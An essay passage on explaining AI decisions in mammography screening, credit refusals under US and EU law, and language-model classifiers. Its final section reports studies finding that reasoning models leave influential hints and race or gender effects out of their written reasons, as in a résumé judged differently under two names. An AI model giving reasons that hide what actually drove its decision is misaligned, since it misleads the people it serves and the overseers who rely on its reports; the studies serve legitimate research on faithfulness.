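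London adds that medical theories are often wrong, and that relying on them has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to develop lung cancer and to die than those who did not take them.

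He concludes that doctors should ask how well a system performs a specific task, compared with the alternatives, in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. He argues that using a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk, and he calls a general preference for such models, without proof of a compensating benefit, "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote that phrase and use it against him.

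London also argues that the asthma rule was a sound prediction that would have done harm only if doctors had used it for a decision it had not been tested on. This is correct, and it means that developers must test a model on the decision it will inform. But someone first has to notice the difference between the prediction and the decision, and in the 1990s the researchers noticed it because they could read the rule.

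The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a classifier may depend on something specific to one hospital, such as the metal markers in the chest X-rays. Aspirin acts on the patient's body, wherever the patient is treated. A Swedish drug trial is therefore better evidence about patients in Boston than a Swedish trial of a classifier. Like drug trials, MASAI used random assignment, in this case to decide which women got AI-supported reading, so it measured the effect of using the software and not just a correlation in old records. It measured that effect only at the participating clinics, with their machines and radiologists.

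### False comfort and reliable processes

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues object to rules that would require every medical black box to come with a post hoc explanation. They argue that such an explanation may not be faithful, so a doctor who reads it may think she understands the system when she doesn't. They call this "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that a regulator who approved only easily explained models might exclude the most accurate image models.

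Babic and colleagues would prefer regulators to require well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and rely on the regulator and other experts who have examined the evidence. That works only if somebody has run the trials. Babic and colleagues report that the US regulator, the FDA, had cleared most AI devices because they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, usually without asking for a clinical trial. London's argument gives no reason to trust a device cleared without a trial, however accurate its maker says it is.

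Babic and colleagues also make an exception for a hospital that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a few dialysis machines. They would want an interpretable model there, even if it were less accurate, because patients competing for treatment should be able to see how the hospital chooses among them. A trial can't show that the hospital's method is fair, even if it shows that the method saves lives.

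Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a philosophical basis for relying on tests. They defend computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the same idea to forensic evidence, explains that the view tolerates occasional errors. Evidence of reliability can come from the system's results, the methods and standards its developers followed, and how they maintain it.

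Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only shift the problem of trust to another algorithm. If a second algorithm reports that a skin cancer classifier relied on a mole's size, shape and colour, the doctor has to trust that algorithm, which may be just as opaque as the classifier. This is a good objection to an untested explanation method. It is weaker if testers can change the mole's colour in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes, and it does not apply to a model like the three-rule list.

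They hold that reliability justifies believing a result but does not, on its own, justify acting on it. For example, a doctor may be right to believe that a tumour is malignant and still have to consider with the patient whether to operate. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

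Another difficulty is that an algorithm is reliable only for a particular set of cases. Software may be right for 99% of women and wrong for most women with a rare condition. A woman with that condition should care about the software's accuracy for women who have it, which perhaps nobody has measured.

### Accuracy and benefit

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London that a system's benefit depends on what doctors do with its output, not only on its accuracy. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing that it performs well. They do so most often when they are experts, have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or find it opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand may therefore do more good.

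A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose doctors on their own are right in a share $d$ of cases and the system is right in a share $a$. If doctors adopt the system's answer in a share $f$ of cases, regardless of whether it is right, the final accuracy is

$$d + f\,(a - d).$$

The figures below are invented.

| | Black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone ($d$) | 80% | 80% |
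| System alone ($a$) | 92% | 88% |
| Share of answers adopted ($f$) | 50% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 86.0% | 87.2% |

The readable model wins here by a small margin, and the black box would win if doctors adopted 65% of its answers. So the argument is about how doctors behave, and a trial can settle it. It is a strong objection to anyone who recommends a system because it did well on stored images. It has much less force against MASAI, where the results already include every occasion on which a radiologist wrongly ignored the software or wrongly followed it. (MASAI had no readable system for comparison, so it cannot rule out that one would have done better still.)

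Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also point out that accuracy is not always what doctors want most. They cite interviews in which some pathologists said that software that directs them to a suspicious area need not be very accurate, since they will examine the area anyway. MASAI's marks similarly directed attention to suspicious areas. The three also doubt, as Rudin does, that readable models have to be less accurate.

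Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue more moderately that transparency is valuable for doctors but not necessary. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while an AI model recommends another. If the model is transparent, she may learn that its recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, look into this, and discover a genetic risk she had overlooked. If the model is a black box with a better record than hers, she must either stick to her own judgement, which is more likely to be wrong, or give it up without knowing where she went wrong.

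Lim and colleagues also hope that doctors will learn from such models. In one study they cite, an AI model linked the outcome of a treatment for cardiac arrest to the level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and researchers used this link to develop a new score for choosing patients. Researchers can gain this benefit by studying a model themselves, without every doctor seeing an explanation for every patient. Lim and colleagues accept that greater accuracy may outweigh the benefits of transparency, and they do not extend their argument to explanations that reflect the model poorly.

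Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend those explanations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They note that people rely on human experts even though experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgement. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor predict how an output would change with the input, or decide when to overrule it. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI highlighted parts of the X-ray than when it gave only its output. With the highlighting, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

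To reduce the risk that doctors follow a bad explanation, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring suggest making them record their own judgement first, or wait 30 seconds before they see the AI's answer. A hospital could also use these remedies with a black box, because they don't depend on the explanation.

### Explanations tested on clinicians

The most direct test of explanations as a safeguard is to give clinicians a faulty model and see whether the explanations help them notice the faults. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such an experiment in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

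Each participant judged two cases without AI, three with output from a reasonably accurate model and three with output from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. Participants were right 73% of the time without AI.

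| AI output | Change without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, and that difference could be due to chance. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, although the heat map clearly marked areas outside the lungs. These results count against relying on post hoc explanations to expose a biased model. They also count against treating human review as a sufficient safeguard, because the clinicians had the patient's history, test results and X-ray and still did worse than they would have without the AI.

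If these estimates are right, AI without heat maps does more harm than good once a biased model is used for about one case in five. With heat maps, the threshold is about one in three. But the estimates are uncertain. The confidence interval for the benefit of heat maps with biased models runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the heat maps could still have a useful effect.

The experiment is also a limited test of the strict requirement, because clinicians had to infer from a heat map over the bones that the model had used the patient's age. A plain sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia for patients over 80" might have worked much better. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Lim and colleagues see the result as a reason to improve design and training.

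Later studies have mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews research on explanations in medical imaging and rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Part of any gain could come from rereading, since they saw the same scans each time and the order of conditions was fixed.

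*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better results with explanations, but the study used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often will look helpful in such a study, even if it would also make them follow bad advice. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training read radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation moved their answers towards the right one. Reading a report is easier than interpreting a heat map, so doctors looking at scans might not benefit in the same way.

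The evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on automated systems is so mixed that opposing authors cite the same study. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues as evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring list it among the findings that trouble them, because explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in some cases and increased it in others. Lim and colleagues add that the effect depends on the type of explanation and the subject. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* concludes that explanations may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged.

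The strict interpretability requirement is meant to protect patients from bad models. Explanations seem to help clinicians a little when the model is good, but nobody has shown that they reliably protect patients when it is bad. On present evidence, a hospital choosing between a mammography system with heat maps and one tested in a trial like MASAI should choose the one tested in the trial.

### What a trial cannot promise

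A good trial result applies to people and equipment like those in the trial. Researchers tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 stored mammograms from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. It found 54.1% of the cancers that came to light over 39 months, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, and its specificity was only slightly lower. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the new data differed enough from the old to require a different threshold, which the silent run allowed the researchers to discover before any patient was affected.

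Trials are less able to show whether screening works for rare groups. Suppose 1% of the women in MASAI had an unusual condition that changes how a mammogram looks. About 530 of them would have been in the AI group, and at the trial's average rate of roughly 8 cancers per 1,000 women, about four would have had cancer. Even if screening had found all four cancers, its true sensitivity for such women could be as low as 47%, since at that sensitivity it would still find all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). If sensitivity for these women were 40% instead of 80%, the trial's overall sensitivity would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Gommers and colleagues did find that the improvement in sensitivity held across age groups and levels of breast density, but those groups are large.

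Knowing which features the software uses would be most useful here. If a radiologist could see that it relied on a pattern that breast implants hide, for instance, she would know that it might miss cancers in women with implants before it missed any. But the available explanations for image networks do not reliably show which features a network uses. The practical alternative is to collect more cases from the affected group, which requires someone to think of that group first.

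Equipment and software also change. The first woman joined MASAI in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026, so a hospital that buys the product today may get a newer version than the one in the trial. Even if the software stays the same, a new scanner's images may lead to slightly lower risk scores, and then some cancers that would have gone to two radiologists will go to one. Lim and colleagues warn that people who rely on automation can lose skills, and a radiologist who has worked with the software for ten years may be a weaker check on it than one who has just started.

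### Monitoring after the trial

London wanted hospitals to keep auditing these systems after introducing them, and the British researchers also call for continuous monitoring. How quickly monitoring can reveal a fault depends on what the hospital counts.

A change in the risk scores gives the earliest warning. A hypothetical clinic might screen 20,000 women a year and normally send 10% of examinations to two radiologists. That is 167 out of 1,667 examinations in an average month, and the number would usually vary by chance by no more than about 25. If a software update raised the share to 12%, the monthly number would rise to about 200, and the clinic would probably notice within a month or two. This check doesn't require knowing which women have cancer or which features the software uses. An explanation might then help engineers find out why the scores had changed.

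However, a stable share does not prove that the software is still finding cancers. Cancers detected at screening are a better measure, and interval cancers are better still, but interval cancers are few and take up to two years to appear. At MASAI's rate, the clinic would have about 31 interval cancers for each year's screening. An increase of 20%, the limit the trial was designed to exclude, would add six, which is about the size of ordinary year-to-year variation, so a single clinic could not detect it. A national programme with a million screenings a year would have about 1,550 interval cancers, and an extra 310 would be unmistakable. It could also count them separately by scanner, software version and group of women, provided that clinics record and share these details.

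## Credit decisions and the legal duty to give the real reasons

Trials can justify trust in mammography software without anyone explaining its output to the women it screens. But in the United States and the European Union, a company that denies people credit because of a classifier's score generally owes them an explanation, however accurate the classifier is. Courts and regulators in both places have also had to decide whether that explanation must name the features the classifier actually used.

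### Specific reasons under American law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also requires them to give specific reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing an application, closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

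Regulation B does not let a lender explain a denial only by saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which in effect requires faithful explanations. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repaying a loan, such as the commentary's example, "age of automobile".

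The rules don't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted, so the lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. They also set no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If an applicant passes automated scoring and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

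Many lenders use a checklist of common reasons for denying credit. Under an appendix to Regulation B, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, ticking the closest item is not enough. A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Otherwise, an applicant might gather references from finance companies, which the lender would not consider.

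### The two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied these rules to black boxes. The bureau concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence, and that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In an endnote, it described post hoc explanations as approximations that lenders must be able to validate, and warned that this might not be possible with less interpretable models. A second circular, 2023-03, covered the proper use of the sample checklists.

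The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in the CFPB notice *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025): it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it saw no strong reason for anyone to rely on documents that are generally not binding. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The bureau also claimed that its guidance had in many instances conflicted with the wording of the statutes, but neither of its two examples is one of these circulars.

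The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary were not on the list, so lenders still owe applicants accurate reasons. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows from the commentary alone, because the words "actually considered or scored" have no exception for complicated models. Lenders no longer have the explicit warning about post hoc explanations, and may feel less pressure to heed it. The bureau said it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require, but noted that the Federal Trade Commission, the banking regulators and the states have overlapping powers.

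### One refusal, two sets of reasons

Even with a simple formula, "the principal reasons" can be ambiguous. Suppose a lender scores applicants by

$$S = I + 10H + 2J - D,$$

where $I$ is yearly income in thousands of dollars, $H$ is the number of years since the last missed payment (up to five), $J$ is the number of years in the current job and $D$ is existing debt in thousands of dollars. The pass mark is 60. An applicant earns $42,000, missed a payment two years ago, has been in her job for four years and owes $30,000. Her score is 42 + 20 + 8 − 30 = 40, so the lender refuses her.

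Regulation B prescribes no method for choosing the reasons, but its commentary accepts two. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the chosen average.

| Factor | Her points | Average, barely approved | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
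|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 42 | 44 | 2 | 60 | 18 |
| Time since last missed payment | 20 | 34 | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Time in current job | 8 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Debt | −30 | −33 | −3 | −20 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 61 | 21 | 75 | 35 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces "time since last missed payment" and "time in current job". The second produces "income" and "debt". The two letters have nothing in common, yet both are lawful and both are faithful, since all four factors count in the formula and the arithmetic is right. People who barely got a loan earned about as much as she did and owed slightly more, but had longer clean records. The typical applicant was simply richer. Faithfulness therefore narrows the choice of explanation without settling it, because somebody still has to choose the comparison. (Attribution methods involve the same choice. For a formula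 that just adds up points, SHAP with all applicants as its baseline gives the shortfalls in the last column with the signs reversed.)

She can't learn from either letter how to get a loan. She needs 20 more points, which she could gain by earning $20,000 more or paying off $20,000 of debt. Or she could keep her job and miss no payments for two years, which would add 24 points. If she gets the letter about income and debt, she may never realise that waiting would be enough.

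Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. Suppose the lender switches to a model that takes 25 points from anyone who owes more than $25,000 and has been in their job for less than five years. This applicant loses the 25 points, and she would get all of them back if either fact changed. There is no correct way to divide the loss between debt and job, and a large neural network may contain many such combinations. The lender can still change one entry at a time, rerun the application and report which changes would have reversed the decision. If it uses an attribution method instead, it has to check that the method describes the model correctly, as the withdrawn endnote warned.

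### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the courts call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people who face an automated decision to this information. The agency appealed, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. It had sent CK a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court thought this was too little for her to understand how the score was produced.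 The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed the data about CK that the agency had used, the formula, the value CK had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

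The Vienna court also noticed that the score and other information the agency had sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The information she received apparently did not describe the calculation used to refuse her the contract. In February 2022 the court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It asked what makes information "meaningful", whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens if it contains a trade secret.

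The CJEU put the case on hold until it had decided *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A man who had been refused credit because of his SCHUFA score had asked for the logic behind it. The Court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid its duties by arguing that the bank makes the final decision.

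### What the Court required

The CJEU answered the Vienna court in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them tell which of their data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the calculation is complicated.

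The explanation has to be concise and intelligible to the person who receives it, so neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court reasoned that people have a right to an explanation so that they can give their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. Publishing the secret weights of COMPAS would satisfy its critics among researchers, but by the Court's reasoning it might still leave a defendant without an adequate explanation.

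The Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the loan example, this might be "with debts of $10,000 you would have been approved". A company can give this kind of counterfactual explanation even if its model is a black box, but the explanation has to be true of the model that made the decision. If the profiling that led to CK's refusal differed from the result the agency reported to her, the agency has to explain the difference.

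The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It also noted that CK's right to check her personal data comes from a different part of Article 15, which gives her access to the data themselves. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law conflicted with this requirement because it generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

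The procedure for trade secrets may do more than the right to an explanation to make explanations faithful. CK had grounds to doubt her explanation only because she was refused despite a good score. If the agency had sent her a poor score with the same false account of equal weights, she would have had no reason to question it. A judge with the real formula could have compared it with that account. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU only interprets the law, so the Vienna court must decide what CK receives.

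### The AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the final decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model can be both.

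| Article | Who must comply | Requirement | Start date for credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Enough transparency, including instructions, for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system, overrule it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, at least on paper |

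None of these articles requires an interpretable model. The instructions under Article 13 must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks, and must include information that helps to explain the output "where applicable". That qualifier would be pointless if every high-risk system had to come with an explanation of its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and must stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The clinicians followed biased models despite the heat maps, which suggests that such awareness is hard to achieve.

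Under Article 86, a refused applicant asks the lender for an explanation. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, explains that the provider never answers such requests and only has to give the lender the information needed to explain the decision. In CK's case, the duty to explain would probably have fallen on the phone operator, whereas the GDPR put it on the credit agency. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the SCHUFA ruling its main use in lending will be for decisions that a score influenced but did not largely determine.

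Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. A provider that has put a type of system on the market by the relevant date may keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An opaque scoring model from 2027 could therefore stay in use for years.

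The postponement covers only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is in none of them. In the consolidated text, Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without a special date apply from 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading refused borrowers have had this right since then. However, the postponed sections include the provider's duty to supply instructions and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows, the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any, and a court may have to settle the question.

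### Contesting, improving and detecting discrimination

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said the American notices are meant to let applicants correct mistakes and improve their credit, and to discourage lenders from discriminating. Each of these purposes needs a different kind of explanation.

To contest a decision, people mainly need to know which data the company used and what those data were. Suppose the lender's records show that the applicant in the example last missed a payment two years ago, when it was actually five. Her true score is 70, so she should have got the loan. The letter about missed payments would lead her to the error. The letter about income and debt would not, although it is equally lawful and faithful. A complete list of the entries about her would serve her better than a short list of reasons. An unfaithful letter would be even worse, because it might lead her to check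 an entry that had no effect on the decision.

An applicant who wants to improve her chances needs to know which changes would alter the result. A counterfactual explanation is enough if it is faithful for her application and the change in question. An attribution may not be enough, as the three wolf models showed. Advice that is correct today can also be useless in two years if the lender has changed the model or the pass mark.

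Faithful reasons matter most for detecting discrimination, because a lender that discriminates will prefer to give a harmless reason. Yet even a true reason reveals little about discrimination. "Length of residence" may be the real reason for thousands of refusals. If one ethnic group moves house more often than others, the lender will refuse a larger share of its members, but no applicant can see this from a single letter. Detecting it requires counting refusals by group, as ProPublica counted errors by race for COMPAS.

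The bureau quoted American judges who argued that the duty to explain deters discrimination, because lenders know they will have to give their reasons. Congress added the duty in 1976, when a loan officer who rejected an applicant because of race would usually have known it. A lender that doesn't know what its model has learned can't be deterred in the same way, although having to find the reasons may alert it to discrimination.

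### Reasons after the decision

The duty to give reasons begins when a lender refuses somebody, and it does not require anyone to examine the model's features before the lender starts using the model. Applicants who get a loan receive no reasons, even if the model has approved a debt they cannot repay. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act will require providers to supply usable information and allow for human control before they sell a system, but will not require every feature to be visible.

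In practice, the American duty still puts pressure on lenders before they deploy a model, because a lender that cannot work out its reasons for refusing credit will break the law the first time it refuses an applicant. The duty bans some black boxes, but it is narrower than the strict requirement that a classifier be interpretable before use. It covers the principal reasons for individual refusals, and a lender can meet it by testing a model from outside if the tests are good enough.

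The reasons also don't have to be good ones. If a model learned to give people with old cars lower scores because of some accident in its training data, the lender could comply by writing "age of automobile" in every letter. The applicants would at least know the reason, and one of them might question its relevance.

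## Language models that classify people and state their reasons

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. An employer can use one as a classifier by giving it a job description and a résumé and asking whether to interview the candidate, yes or no. The employer needs no labelled examples and can change the categories by rewriting the instruction. The model can also write reasons for a decision, which seems to give a lender an easy way to explain a refusal.

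The employer can also ask the model for its reasons. A chain of thought is text in which a model works towards its answer, and developers train reasoning models to write a long one before they answer.

### Why the reasons are more output

The model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which mix in information from the rest of the text. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats these steps. It produces both the label and the reasons for it this way.

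Reasons that the model writes after the label cannot have caused it. Reasons written beforehand can affect the label, because each new word depends on the earlier ones, but the label also depends directly on the résumé, including the name at the top. The name may also have influenced which reasons the model wrote. Nothing in the process compares the reasons with the calculation that produced the label, whereas LIME at least varies the input and measures how the output changes.

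### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers test whether a model's written reasons are faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the answers. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

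Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 exam questions. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The figures also depend on the grading method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

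People who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that words acknowledging the hint appeared in 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence when it checks its answer at the end. Searching for mentions of the hint can therefore mislead in both directions. The objection matters less to a rejected applicant, because if he would have got the interview under another name, reasons that leave out the name do not tell him what he needs to know.

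### Reasons that help to predict other answers

Exam hints are artificial, and newer models are misled by them less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether a model's reasons help an observer predict its other answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on seven datasets. Six described people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might resign, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas.

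The observer, another language model, saw one case and the first model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features. It did this once with the first model's explanation and once without it. If $A_0$ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

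$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, an observer who improves from 80% to 86% accuracy has gained 6 of the 20 available points, a score of 30%. The measured scores ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Every model's explanations helped, so written reasons carry some information.

However, Mayne and colleagues found that most of the help remained when they replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped 88–95% as much as the originals, depending on the model family. The originals helped slightly more in all five families, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings. But observers seem to benefit mainly from reading a sensible reason for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

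All five observer models predicted wrongly after reading 5–15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Comparing the two answers shows that the stated principle did not determine the choice, which neither answer would reveal on its own.

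When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more likely to mislead if the two people differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

### The hiring study

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models for bias in decisions about job applicants. The study used 111 real résumés from people in information technology and changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, such as a reminder that it is illegal.

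With little other context, the warnings worked and the models showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

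Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias was about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted a possible cause, the part of Meta's careers page that praised varied backgrounds.

The measurable bias disappeared when the three commercial models were asked for brief reasons before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. So writing reasons first can improve a decision, but an employer could not rely on it to remove bias.

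Karvonen and Marks looked for signs of the bias in the written reasons, both by searching for keywords and by having GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet as a reasoning model, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns, and its reasoning contained no acknowledgment of this.

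One of these résumés belonged to a military technician with about 20 years' experience. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model listed the government background and the clumsy format as weaknesses, but called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, it listed the same two weaknesses and rejected him because he might not be in the top tier. A recruiter who read only Baker's rejection would find nothing wrong with it. A lender that copied reasons like these into a refusal letter might break the rule that the stated reasons must be the real ones.

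### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by intervening inside the models. They ran a separate set of invented cases through each model and recorded the lists of numbers in every layer. They averaged the lists for cases with White-coded names, did the same for Black-coded names, and took the difference. The rescaled difference is a direction $u$ along which the model's numbers vary with race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

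Any list of numbers $v$ has a value along the race direction, written $\langle v, u \rangle$. Let $b$ be the midpoint between the two groups' average values. While the model read a résumé, the edit replaced each list with

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v, u \rangle - b\bigr)\,u,$$

and did the same for gender, at every word and in every layer. Suppose the average value is 5 for White names and 1 for Black names, so the midpoint is 3. A list with a value of 4.6 moves down by 1.6, and one with a value of 1.2 moves up by 1.8. Both now have the value 3, and the rest of what they encode stays the same.

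Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on four models with downloadable weights. The bias that remained after the edit was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general-knowledge exam fell by 0.5 points or less for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

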